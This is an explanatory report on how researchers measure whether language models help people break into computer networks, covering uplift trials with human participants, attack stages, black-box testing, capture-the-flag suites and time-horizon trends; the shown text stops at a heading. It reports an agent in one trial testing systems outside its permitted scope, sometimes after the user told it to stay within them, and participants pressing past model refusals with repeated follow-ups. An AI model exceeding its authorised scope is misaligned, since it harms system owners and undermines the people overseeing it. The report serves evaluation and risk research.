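# Measuring Whether Language Models Help Attackers Break Into Networks They Know Little About

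## Uplift, attack stages and what a tester can know about a network

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from very large collections of text and software to write both on request. A model that can find flaws in a program to repair them can also find them for someone who wants to exploit them. The companies that build the most capable models, government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and independent researchers therefore test how far these models help people break into computer networks. Companies consider the results when deciding whether and how to release a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, reports that under their safety policies, its members typically watch for two developments: a model that enables people with little security training to carry out sophisticated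 attacks, and a model that completes an attack without human involvement.

Measuring how much a model helps people requires human participants, or at least a good estimate of what people could do unaided, while measuring what a model does alone requires neither. The public evidence contains both kinds of measurement, and the two are easy to confuse.

### Uplift and capability

Uplift is the gain in an attacker's success, speed or reach with a model, compared with the same attacker without it. For success, it is a difference between two probabilities:

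uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success without the model)

Neither probability is meaningful until the tester has specified the attacker, the task and the time allowed. The tester also has to define "without the model". Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, ask testers to let the comparison group keep its search engine, documentation and other ordinary tools, because any model would look useful when compared with a group that had no tools.

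Capability is what a model can do in a test, whether or not that adds to what attackers could already do. A model with the same capability can give different attackers very different amounts of uplift. In an invented example, the task is to read one protected file on a small company's simulated network within eight hours, and the model succeeds on its own in 80% of attempts. An experienced security professional succeeds 85% of the time without the model and 90% with it, an uplift of 5 percentage points. A novice succeeds 2% of the time without the model and 50% with it, an uplift of 48 points.

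The novice in this example does much better with the model than without it, but worse than the model does alone. This can happen when a person steers the model away from a good lead or gives up early. To detect it, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing three groups: people alone, the model alone, and people working with the model. They also measure synergy by dividing the joint result by the better of the two separate results. Synergy is about 1.06 (0.90/0.85) for the professional and about 0.63 (0.50/0.80) for the novice.

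Vaccaro and colleagues prefer to express uplift as a ratio, success with the model divided by success without it. The professional's ratio is 1.06 and the novice's is 25. A ratio has no units, which makes it easier to compare tasks with different scoring, but it is unstable when unaided success is near zero. If no unaided novice finishes and at least one aided novice does, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a warning that the model has given people an ability they lacked, but in a small trial a single lucky finisher could produce the same result. A difference in success rates is more stable but can make a large change look small. A rise from 0.1% to 1% is less than one percentage point, yet across thousands of would-be attackers it means ten times as many break-ins. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest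 and colleagues, 2026), a trial that the research organisation RAND ran for AISI, reports differences. On the easiest attack they were 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants, though the study's estimates for completing whole attacks were mostly not statistically significant.

Measuring success within a time limit doesn't capture how fast attackers work or how many targets they reach. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) distinguish "capability uplift", which lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", which lets attackers work faster and on a larger scale. The professional in the example might finish in one hour instead of seven and move on to six more companies, but a test of success within eight hours would still record 5 points.

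### The stages of an intrusion

Breaking into a network takes several steps, and a model may help with some and not with others. This is the usual order:

- **Reconnaissance:** the attacker finds out which machines and services the target has and which of them respond from outside.
- **First access:** the attacker turns one of those findings into control of a machine or an account, a foothold from which the attack can continue.
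- **Gaining privileges:** the attacker raises the rights of that account, for instance from ordinary user to administrator.
- **Moving between machines:** the attacker uses the foothold to enter other computers on the same network.
- **Reaching the objective:** the attacker does what the intrusion was for, such as copying records or stopping a service.

Security professionals divide attacks more finely. The defence company Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain has seven stages, including preparing tools before the attack and setting up a channel to control compromised machines. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of how real attackers behave, sorts their actions into tactics (what the attacker wants at that moment) and techniques (how the attacker gets it). In real intrusions, attackers also return to earlier stages, repeating reconnaissance from each new machine they reach.

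Avoiding detection is not listed separately because it is part of all five stages. Rodriguez and colleagues found that tests of AI models often overlooked both this and the related task of keeping access after gaining it, and focused much more on exploiting flaws.

The stages matter to uplift because an attacker must pass all of them. The chance of finishing is the product of the chances of passing each stage, given success at the stages before. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of passing each of four stages and a 10% chance of passing a fifth. The chance of finishing is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 6.6%. A model that made the four easy stages certain would raise this to only 10%, while one that only improved the hard stage, to 50%, would raise it to about 33%. A high score on a task that attackers already find easy is therefore weak evidence of uplift. Rodriguez and colleagues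 look for the hard stages, or bottlenecks, by asking how much time, effort and knowledge each stage takes a human attacker, and how well the attacker can repeat it at scale.

### What the tester knows and where the tester starts

Organisations have long paid for penetration tests, which are authorised, simulated attacks meant to find weaknesses before criminals do. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015), written for businesses that handle payment cards, classifies these tests by how much the client tells the tester beforehand. In a black-box test, the client provides no information. In a white-box test, the client may provide full details of the network and its applications, and in a grey-box test, the client may provide partial details.

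The Council sees little value in black-box tests because it wants a client's defences checked thoroughly, and testers who must first work out what is there may need more time and money to do that. Someone who wants to know what an outsider could do will prefer a black-box test, since working out what is there is part of what the test should measure. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of automated penetration testing, treats the tester's uncertainty about the target as the central difficulty of black-box work, because the tester has only the target's outward-facing services to go on and must infer the rest from how they respond.

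These labels describe the information a tester has, not the tester's access. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, from the US government's standards institute, NIST, covers access separately. An external test starts outside the organisation's defences. An internal test starts behind them, with the tester in the position of a trusted employee or of an attacker who has already got past the perimeter. NIST notes that when the same people do both, they usually do the external test first, so that they don't bring to it inside knowledge that a real outsider would lack.

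Credentials are passwords, keys and similar proofs of identity that let their holder log in. They look like information because they are strings of characters, but they provide access. Information, access and credentials can each let an attacker skip a different part of the attack. Someone who finds an old network diagram has information but no way in, and the diagram shortens reconnaissance. A visitor who plugs a laptop into an unguarded socket in the lobby has access and is past the perimeter, even without a diagram or password. A criminal who buys an employee's stolen password has a credential but may know nothing about what lies behind the login page. That password may provide first access and, if it belongs to an administrator, high privileges as well.

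In practice, testers often receive access and information together. NIST describes internal testers who receive a user's level of access along with the information that such a user would have. Peng and colleagues describe grey-box tests as the usual way to imitate insiders with legitimate access, so a label for what the tester knows also comes to imply access. Tests of language models can combine the two as well. In the benchmark from *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the richest of three information levels adds the target services, their known vulnerabilities and the necessary credentials. When a model does better with such a package, nobody can tell which part helped.

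In AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, staff used several models, from different starting points, to look for weaknesses in a staging copy of the institute's own research platform. In one approach, a white-box test, a model read the platform's source code. In another, a model worked inside the running system, starting with an ordinary researcher's access and trying to reach data that a researcher should not see. Reading the code produced the most reports of serious problems but also the most noise, and an experienced engineer judged many of the reported problems less serious than the model had rated them or impossible to exploit in practice. The model with access found a real five-step route to other users' data. The two approaches differed in more than information and access, so the results illustrate how a starting point can affect what a tester finds but are not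 a controlled comparison.

### Chatbots, agents, scaffolds and token budgets

A chatbot answers questions. If an answer contains an instruction, a person has to carry it out, see what happened and come back with the next question. With an agent, software runs the commands that the model writes, returns the output to the model and prompts it for the next step until the model reaches the goal or hits a limit. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) names three additions that turn a language model into an agent: tools, feedback from the environment, and memory that persists from step to step.

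The scaffold is the software that determines which tools the model has, how the model keeps notes and what happens when a command fails, so a test result reflects both the model and the scaffold. Peng and colleagues ran 13 open-source scaffolds on the same model. One scored 42 on their benchmark and another scored 83.

A token is a short piece of text, in English about three-quarters of a word on average. A token budget caps how much text the model may read and write in one attempt, so it works much like a time limit for an agent. Agents use tokens quickly because the scaffold keeps feeding earlier notes and outputs back to the model. Budgets in published tests differ widely. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which covers a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, used caps of 2.5 million tokens for the easier puzzles, 50 million for the harder ones and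 100 million for attacks on simulated networks. The cap affects the result. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that each doubling of the computing used in an attempt added about the same amount of progress, and it found no plateau.

How uplift relates to a model's capability depends on whether the novice has a chatbot or an agent. With a chatbot, the novice still has to understand the advice, type the commands and notice when something has gone wrong, whereas with an agent they may only have to state a goal. In the invented example, the novice's 50% would then move towards the model's own 80%. For people who could do almost nothing unaided, the model's solo score would become a fair estimate of their uplift. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* has a conclusion of this kind as its title. Using the solo score this way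 assumes that the novice can obtain a working scaffold, pay for the tokens and get past any safeguards on the released model, such as refusals or monitoring.

### Why limited information matters

An outside attacker may start with little more than a company's name. NIST's guide describes external tests in which testers search public registration records and other open sources before looking for machines that respond. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey of the field, describes first access as the point where an agent has to use such findings to try to break into a live service.

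Most tests of language models start at a later stage of an attack. In a capture-the-flag task, a self-contained security puzzle solved by recovering a hidden string, the tester supplies the target and the solver can assume that it has a weakness. The Frontier Model Forum lists the explicit objective as one way these tasks differ from real conditions, in which an attacker faces much more ambiguity. Even knowing that a weakness exists helps the solver, since a real intruder doesn't know whether more searching will find anything. Simulated networks can require far more exploration, but the tester may still supply the starting position. AISI limited its conclusion about Claude Mythos Preview to small, weakly defended systems "where access to a network has been gained".

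Some tests require the agent to search for flaws. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) places 36 artificial flaws behind ordinary, safe parts of web applications, so an agent must reach the right place before it can attack anything. A limited-information test goes further, giving the attacker a goal and a starting point but little or no information about the target's layout or weaknesses. OpenAI's safety policy uses similar terms for its highest level of cyber risk, which includes a model that attacks well-defended systems "given only a high level desired goal".

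Showing participants the way into a network can distort a measurement of uplift in either direction. Suppose another invented novice, working unaided, finds a way in 5% of the time and then completes the rest of the intrusion 20% of the time, for an overall success rate of 1%. If a model raises the second figure to 50% but doesn't help with the search, overall success rises to 2.5%, an uplift of 1.5 points. A tester who shows everyone the way in will instead measure a rise from 20% to 50%, or 30 points. If the model mainly helps with the search, raising the first figure to 60% and the second only to 25%, overall success rises to 15%. The true uplift is then 14 points, but the same tester will measure 5.

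Tests that supply more information are still useful. Many real attackers have bought a password, used to work at the company, or are willing to spend months on reconnaissance that no test budget would cover. For them, a foothold or a network diagram may be the realistic starting point. Starting with more information or access also lets a tester examine the later stages of an attack, which an agent that never gets in will not reach. When an agent fails a limited-information test, the overall score alone does not show whether it was unable to attack or ran out of tokens before finding a way in.

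## Trials that compare people with and without AI

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give some people a model, leave others with their ordinary tools, and compare how far the two groups get. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call these experiments human uplift studies and note that they increasingly inform decisions about deploying AI systems. Most are randomised controlled trials, in which researchers randomly choose who gets the model. With enough participants, the two groups then have similar skills and motivation on average, so a large difference in results is most likely due to the model.

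### An early experiment at Meta

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 62 Meta employees, half of them specialists in offensive security and half technical staff without that background. Each person spent an hour attacking a practice machine using a search engine, then an hour attacking a different machine using a search engine and a chatbot running Meta's Llama 3 405B model. They knew only the machine's network address and that the goal was to take full control of it. The researchers counted how many of four phases each person completed: scanning the machine, spotting a possible weakness, getting in, and taking full control.

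The 31 novices completed 39 phases with the chatbot and 32 without it, or 22% more, but they could have completed 124, so their completion rate rose only from 26% to 31%. The experts completed 6% fewer phases with the chatbot than without it. Neither change was statistically significant, which usually requires a p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the chatbot had no effect) below 0.05. The p-value was 0.34 for novices and 0.75 for experts. No novice took full control of a machine in either hour.

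Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret, because the study randomised only which machine each person attacked first, and the hour with the chatbot always came second. Participants may have done better in that hour because they had just practised, or worse because they were tired or late for a meeting.

Of the 31 novices, 22 said they had learned faster with the chatbot, but Wan and colleagues found almost no relationship between how favourably the novices rated it and how much time it saved them.

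### RAND's trial of 157 people

Aguirre and colleagues ran a larger trial for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. It avoided the problem of order by giving AI to half of its 157 participants and not to the other half. None were expert hackers. The researchers sorted them into skill tiers, with novices at the bottom and "technical participants" above them, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. The AI group used leading chatbots of 2025: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants had eight hours.

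The challenges covered network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. They included three attack chains, each a series of questions that followed an attack from start to finish. The order of the questions may hint at what to look for next, which is help a real intruder doesn't get.

Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. The uplifts of 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants came from the easiest chain. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but neither difference was statistically significant. Most of the differences in completing whole chains were not significant either.

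A trial of this size could easily have missed an uplift of 18 points, so this result does not show that the chatbots gave no uplift.

### Why an 18-point difference may not be significant

Splitting 157 people evenly into two tiers and two groups would put about 40 in each, so take 40 novices with AI and 40 without as an illustration. Say that 10 of the unaided novices finish the easiest chain (25%) and 17 of the aided ones do (42.5%). The difference is 17.5 points, close to the trial's figure. Another 80 novices would give a somewhat different answer, and the standard error measures how much such answers typically vary:

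standard error = √(0.25 × 0.75 / 40 + 0.425 × 0.575 / 40) ≈ 0.104

The standard error is 10.4 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from −3 to 38 points. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not significant (p ≈ 0.10). But an uplift of 35 points fits the data about as well as no uplift does, because both are 17.5 points from the estimate.

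Statistical power is the probability that a trial will produce a significant result when a real effect of a given size exists. If AI raised novices' success from 25% to 43%, a trial with 40 people per group would detect it only about 40% of the time. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which would take about 108 novices per group, or 216 in all. RAND recruited 157 people across all its tiers. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55%, like the 5-point difference among technical participants, would take more than 1,500 people per group.

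Statistical power also depends on how well people do unaided. If none of the 40 unaided novices had finished and 7 of the 40 aided ones had, the difference would again be 17.5 points, but this time it would be significant (p ≈ 0.01). Trials with hard tasks can therefore detect uplift with fewer people, as long as some aided participants succeed. On RAND's harder chains almost none did, which limits how much uplift those chatbots could have given, but only loosely. If none of 40 aided novices finishes a chain, their true success rate could still be as high as 7%.

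The evidence that novices gained more than technical participants is weaker still. Novices gained 18 points and technical participants gained 5, and the 13-point difference is subject to the uncertainty in both figures. If technical participants went from 50% to 55%, again with 40 per group, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −17 to 43 points. Aguirre and colleagues call their evidence on this limited, and suggest that the difference may be an example of "skill-levelling", a pattern in other studies in which AI helps the least skilled people most.

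Other evidence suggests that AI helps skilled people more than novices. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a three-day capture-the-flag competition run by Hack The Box, a company that provides hacking practice and training. The company compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 human-only teams and found large productivity gains for experienced teams but weaker results for less skilled ones. Differences in prompting may explain this. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), a study of another live competition, found that experts wrote detailed, technical prompts, while novices wrote poor ones that led to errors and failed tasks. Neither was a randomised trial, so the people who used AI well may have differed from the others in many ways. The explanation is still plausible, because AI tools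 depend on good instructions and experts are more likely to know what to ask for.

### Help at the start and help throughout

AI helped RAND's novices most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and contrast it with "execution" uplift, which would appear at every step. They think the chatbots gave novices some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue.

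When AI improves only the first step of a chain, the completion rate rises by fewer points than the success rate on that step. For example, an unaided novice might have a 40% chance of answering the first of four questions and a 60% chance of answering each later one they reach. The chance of finishing is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 9%. If AI raises the first figure to 70% and changes nothing else, the chance of finishing becomes about 15%, a gain of only 6 points compared with 30 on the first question. A trial with 40 people per group would probably detect the 30-point gain but usually miss the 6-point one. RAND reported clearer gains on early questions than on whole chains, which is what one would expect if AI mostly helped people get started.

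Whether AI also helped with the later questions is harder to work out, because AI changes who reaches them. Suppose 10 strong novices in each group get past the first question unaided, and AI helps another 10 weaker novices get past it. If strong novices answer the second question 60% of the time and weaker ones 20%, then 60% of the people who reach it without AI will succeed, against 40% of those who reach it with AI. AI will seem to have made people worse at the second question even though it had no effect on that question. Researchers can avoid this by counting everyone who started the chain, but that brings back the problem of small differences and low power.

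The speed ratios have a similar weakness, since they cover only people who completed a challenge. Some of the aided finishers might not have finished without AI, and they were probably slower than the other aided finishers. If so, 2.2 understates how much AI would speed up a given novice.

Onboarding uplift matters to defenders even when few people complete the attack, because someone who would have given up at the first obstacle may now keep trying. Aguirre and colleagues advise companies' security teams to prepare for more persistent attackers. They also want future studies to focus on bottleneck tasks.

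### What refusals did to participants

Half of the participants with AI (roughly 39 of about 78) had a model refuse at least one of their requests. Of those, 40% (roughly 16) needed three or more follow-ups. Aguirre and colleagues say that this made participants less efficient.

These figures alone can't show how much the refusals reduced uplift, because the refusals were not randomly assigned. People who asked more questions, or who got far enough to ask about the most sensitive steps, were probably refused more often, so the participants with the most refusals may have been the most successful. A cleaner test would add a third group using the same models with the safeguards off.

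RAND's trial measured how much help people could get from released products, so its results include the time they lost to refusals. The volunteers in Meta's experiment instead used a version of Llama 3 without moderation. An attacker with an equally capable but unrestricted model could expect at least as much help as RAND's participants had, and probably more.

### The retest with an agent

By the time RAND published the trial in May 2026, newer models had replaced the ones its participants used. Four weeks later, RAND published a retest of the same challenges using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the model usage for all of them cost less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it simple instructions that contained no meaningful security knowledge, and otherwise did little more than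 step in when a process hung.

The retest was not a randomised trial and included no novices. The researchers who ran it knew that the challenges could be solved and could recognise when something had stalled. RAND concludes that anyone able to install Claude Code could now do the same, which is a reasonable inference because the researchers contributed so little. RAND acknowledges that some non-technical people may still find the installation daunting, but expects this barrier to fall quickly, partly because chatbots can help.

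Another difficulty is that the retest used newer models and also ran them as agents instead of chatbots. Separating the two effects would require giving people the newer models as chatbots or running the 2025 models as agents. RAND also saw one model use progress that a different model had already made on a target, which saved time and money. RAND treats this as a warning about systems that their owners have only partly repaired after an attack. It also means that at least one run did not start from an untouched target, so its time and cost may be too low.

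These problems make the exact figures uncertain, but they are unlikely to account for the whole change. People given chatbots and eight hours almost never completed the harder challenges, while the agent later solved each one in under an hour. RAND adds that such challenges may soon be too easy to distinguish one model from another.

When an agent needs almost no guidance, a person's skill mainly affects how well they would do without the agent. For example, if an agent completed an attack chain 95% of the time no matter who started it, someone who would succeed 1% of the time unaided would gain 94 percentage points, while an expert who would succeed 90% of the time unaided would gain 5.

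The important comparison is then with unaided people, and RAND already had data on them from its trial. Those data should stay useful for longer than the AI group's results, because people without AI probably won't be much better at the same challenges next year, whereas a new model can make the aided results obsolete within months. An evaluator could therefore measure unaided performance carefully once and compare several generations of agents with it, as long as the challenges and the time limit stay the same. The main risk is assuming that the user adds nothing, which a more recent trial suggests is not always true.

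### Experienced testers with an agent

In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people with penetration testing experience and matched them into 20 pairs with similar backgrounds. They randomly selected one person in each pair who could use an agent, while the other had to work without any language model. Each person had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a simulated company network, which had one zone open to the outside and three internal zones behind a firewall. In this limited-information test, participants learned only the address of the entry point and which parts of the network they had permission to attack.

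The agent was Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese model. Yu and colleagues chose the model partly because safety refusals would not often interrupt the work, so the trial provides little evidence about the effect of safeguards.

All 40 participants gained a foothold in the outer zone. Of the 20 people with the agent, 13 (65%) then demonstrated a security problem on an internal machine, compared with 3 of the 20 (15%) without it, an uplift of 50 percentage points. Ignoring the pairing, a 95% interval runs from about 24 to 76 points, which excludes zero despite the small sample. The aided participants also reported more valid findings, averaging 15.3 each against 5.6, and scored higher than their partners in 18 of the 20 pairs, although the highest individual score came from someone working without AI.

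RAND's novices gained most at the start of an attack, while Yu and colleagues' testers gained most in the later stages. The two groups' starting skills may explain much of this difference. Every unaided tester in Yu and colleagues' trial could already get a foothold, so the agent could not raise that success rate, but most of them then got stuck at the firewall. The gains might have appeared at different stages if RAND had recruited only experienced people, or if Yu and colleagues had recruited only novices.

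Yu and colleagues also ran the agent once on its own. It produced 22 valid findings and a score of 76, which was better than the average for people using it, but it never reached an internal machine. The researchers suggest that people and agents together can make progress that neither makes easily alone. One run is weak evidence for this, because 7 of the 20 people with the agent also failed to reach an internal machine. An agent that did equally well without a person would therefore fail a single run 35% of the time.

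The records of what participants did are more informative. All 20 participants began by handing the whole task to the agent, with a goal and a list of permitted targets. They then intervened 1,131 times in total, about 57 times each, and about a third of those interventions came before a change in the agent's line of attack. When the agent reported to one participant that it had run out of options, the participant asked it to search more widely, and it found another way in and reached the internal network. Another participant accepted a similar report and stopped. The agent working alone spent its time on one application that yielded many findings but no route inside, while a participant stuck on the same application sent the agent elsewhere and got inside.

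Some of these interventions took expertise, but others needed only persistence, such as telling the agent to keep looking, which a novice could also have done. Everyone in the trial had experience of penetration testing, so it can't show how much of the 50-point uplift a novice would have obtained. It also can't show whether a stronger model would have needed the interventions. Both would be worth testing, because this trial suggests that the user sometimes matters, whereas RAND's retest suggests that the user makes little difference.

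The result also depends heavily on one network. Of the 13 aided participants who got inside, 12 used the same entry point. Two of the three unaided participants who succeeded took a different route, which none of the aided participants managed to use. If the network's designers had closed the common entry point, the agent might have found another, or most of the uplift might have disappeared. The interval of 24 to 76 points accounts for chance differences in who took part, but not for the choice of network. Adding participants on the same network would narrow the interval without showing whether the result holds on others, so a better design would spread participants across several networks.

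The agent also led more participants to test systems they were not permitted to test. Fifteen of the 20 participants with the agent did so at least once, compared with 2 of the 20 without it. Sometimes the agent went outside the permitted networks after a participant had told it to stay within them. Professional testers need the owner's permission, so this is a serious problem for them, but it would not matter to a criminal.

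The trial may also have overstated the uplift in practice because it barred the control group from using any language model. In a separate survey by Yu and colleagues, 159 of 167 people with penetration-testing experience had used language models for this work in the previous year, though most respondents were in mainland China and habits elsewhere may differ. If the control participants had similar habits, the trial took away tools they normally relied on. The 50-point gain is relative to having no AI at all. A developer deciding whether to release a new model would also want to know how much it adds to the models attackers already have, which would require a control group that could keep using those models.

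## Capture-the-flag tests and what a solved task proves

Trials with people are slow, so most of the public evidence comes from tests of a model working alone, which an evaluator can repeat for each new model. The most common is the capture-the-flag (CTF) task, which measures capability rather than uplift.

CTFs began as contests between people, and these contests are still popular. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) cites a public register that recorded 192 online competitions in the first eight months of 2025. Past contests have given AI researchers a large supply of ready-made tasks, but reusing them causes some of the problems described below.

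### How a suite is built and scored

The designer of a capture-the-flag (CTF) task builds a small system, such as a web application or an encrypted file, puts a weakness in it, and hides a flag where only someone who exploits the weakness should be able to read it. The solver gets a brief description, access to the system, and any accompanying files, then submits the flag to a program that checks it. Most tasks test one skill, such as breaking weak encryption, attacking a website, or reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. When the solver is an AI agent, evaluators run it in an isolated environment so that one attempt can't affect another.

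Peng and colleagues say CTFs are popular in research because they have fixed answers, graded difficulty and reproducible results. An agent usually scores 1 for the correct flag and 0 for anything else. This scoring is easy to automate, but *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* points out that an agent which completes every step except submitting the flag scores the same as one that never seriously tried.

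An agent may also solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. In an experiment described in the survey, researchers ran one attack scenario 100 times with each of several models. The models' success rates ranged from 25% to 85%, so a single run with any of them could have succeeded or failed. Evaluators therefore make several attempts at each task, calculate the share that succeed, and average those shares over all the tasks at a given level of difficulty.

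AISI's main collection of CTFs, which it calls its narrow cyber suite, has 96 tasks in four tiers. The tiers reflect how much experience a person would typically need to solve the tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the make-up of a 70-task subset that it uses to compare new models with old ones:

| Tier | Experience a person would typically need | Tasks in the subset |
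|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | About 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

The best models solved fewer than 9% of apprentice tasks in late 2023 and 50% by December 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that month. No model had solved an expert task before April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert tasks, averaged over five runs per task.

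An average success rate of 73% can describe quite different abilities. Suppose a model makes five attempts at each of a tier's eight tasks. It could solve every task about three times in four, or it could solve six tasks every time and the other two never, for an average of 75%. In the first case, an attacker who can retry will almost always succeed, since five independent attempts at 73% all fail only about 0.1% of the time. Retrying doesn't help in the second case, because the model fails the same two tasks every time.

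Having only eight tasks also limits what anyone can conclude about expert work in general. If the 40 attempts were independent pieces of evidence, the standard error would be about 7 percentage points. But if the model either always solves a given task or never does, there are only eight independent pieces of evidence, and the standard error is about 16 points. Running each task a hundred times would give a precise score for those eight tasks but wouldn't show how the model would do on others.

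The tiers roughly indicate uplift. Novices would almost never solve an expert task unaided, so the agent's score on expert tasks approximates how much novices would gain from using it. This relies on AISI's judgement about what novices can do, whereas RAND measured it.

### From success rates to time horizons

A tier score stops being informative once models solve nearly every task in the tier. To track progress for longer, AISI also estimates time horizons, using a method from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that the model has an 80% chance of completing. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, has an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes on tasks like those in the suite.

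To calculate this, evaluators first give every task a human completion time. They then fit a curve to the model's results that shows success falling as tasks get longer. The usual choice is a logistic curve:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b × log₂ t))

Here t is the human time, a reflects the model's overall ability, and b is how steeply success falls each time the task doubles in length. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which the curve equals 0.8. If b is 0.7, a model with a 50% chance on one-hour tasks has an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. With the same 50% chance but a b of 0.35, its 80% horizon is about 4 minutes. The 80% horizon therefore depends on b, which evaluators can estimate well only if the model fails some tasks and solves others across a range of lengths.

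AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes its version as a penalised logistic fit, which discourages extreme values of a and b. It also counts a success only if the model achieved it within the token budget under study.

AISI then fits an exponential trend to the horizons of the best models at each date. In November 2025, it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026, every 4.7 months. Those rates multiply the horizon by 2.8 and 5.9 in a year. AISI describes the change as an acceleration, but the two estimates may not cover the same period. The 4.7-month estimate starts in late 2024, when models that reason at length before answering appeared, while the chart in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* that shows an eight-month doubling goes back to early 2023. Leaving out the slower early years could explain some of the difference. Claude Mythos Preview and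 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether their results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

AISI gives several reasons to treat these numbers with caution. Experts have timed themselves on just over a third of the tasks, and the other human times are estimates. The trend rests on a small number of models, although the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one of them is left out. The most serious problem is with the longest tasks. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, the longest would take 12 hours, and few experts have attempted any of the six. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and solved the sixth after AISI removed the cap.

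When a model never fails the longest tasks, the results give little evidence of where its success rate would start to fall. The fitted curve still gives an estimate, but it depends heavily on the curve's assumed shape and on the penalty. AISI therefore reports very wide upper error bars for these two models.

AISI's July 2026 figures have the same problem. It estimated the time horizon of the best models at about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour estimate is an extrapolation, because no task in the suite is that long. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with the larger budget, which shortens the estimated doubling time by more than a third.

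Other groups have found similar rates of growth. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) combined five sets of tasks and estimated a doubling time of about 5 months. A later study by Lyptus Research, which worked with ten professional security experts, estimated 5.7 months for the period since 2024, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results for ordinary software engineering.

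The groups agree much less about the horizons. In June 2025, Peters put the best models' 50% horizon at 6 minutes. AISI's 50% horizon for mid-2025 was over an hour, at least ten times as long. The tasks, human times and number of attempts all differed, and any of these can change a horizon a lot. The doubling time is less sensitive, because an error that makes every horizon ten times too long leaves the rate of growth unchanged. It seems reasonable to believe that horizons have been doubling in about half a year or less, but the "14 hours" figure does not seem to measure how much hacking a model can do unattended.

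### Running out of hard tasks

Cybench, the best-known public collection, quickly became too easy. It contains 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions. Cybench measures a task's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it, and the hardest task took 747 times as long as the easiest. In the original study, no model solved a task that had taken the first team more than 11 minutes.

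Irregular, a company that tests AI models for their developers, reports in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* that the best scores on Cybench rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. Anthropic then reported a score of nearly 100% for Claude Opus 4.6 and described the benchmark as saturated, according to *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026). A saturated test can't show which of two strong models is better, or how much either could improve.

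Irregular has its own private collection, called Atomic Tasks and more recently Atomic Challenges, in which each task tests a single skill. On the hardest tier, models scored close to zero until mid-2025 and about 60% by the end of that autumn. Each score is an average over the strongest models at the time. The scaffolds, meaning the software around the models, also changed, and their improvement accounts for some of the rise.

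Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models on 22 of these challenges. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% in network attack simulation, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85%. In evasion, meaning attacks that must avoid defences or detection, the averages were 52% and 51%. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges at least once, and the two it never solved must have been in evasion, since it never failed in the other two areas.

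Evasion is now the only one of the three areas with room left to measure an improvement, and GPT-6 Astra barely improved on it. This is some evidence that avoiding defences is harder for models to learn than finding flaws, but it comes from only a handful of challenges and one pair of models. The average may also hide gains on some evasion challenges and losses on others, since AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the collection.

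The result matters most for well-defended targets. An attacker has little need for evasion on a network that nobody monitors, so a model that lacks only that skill could do a lot of damage there.

### What a short description gives away

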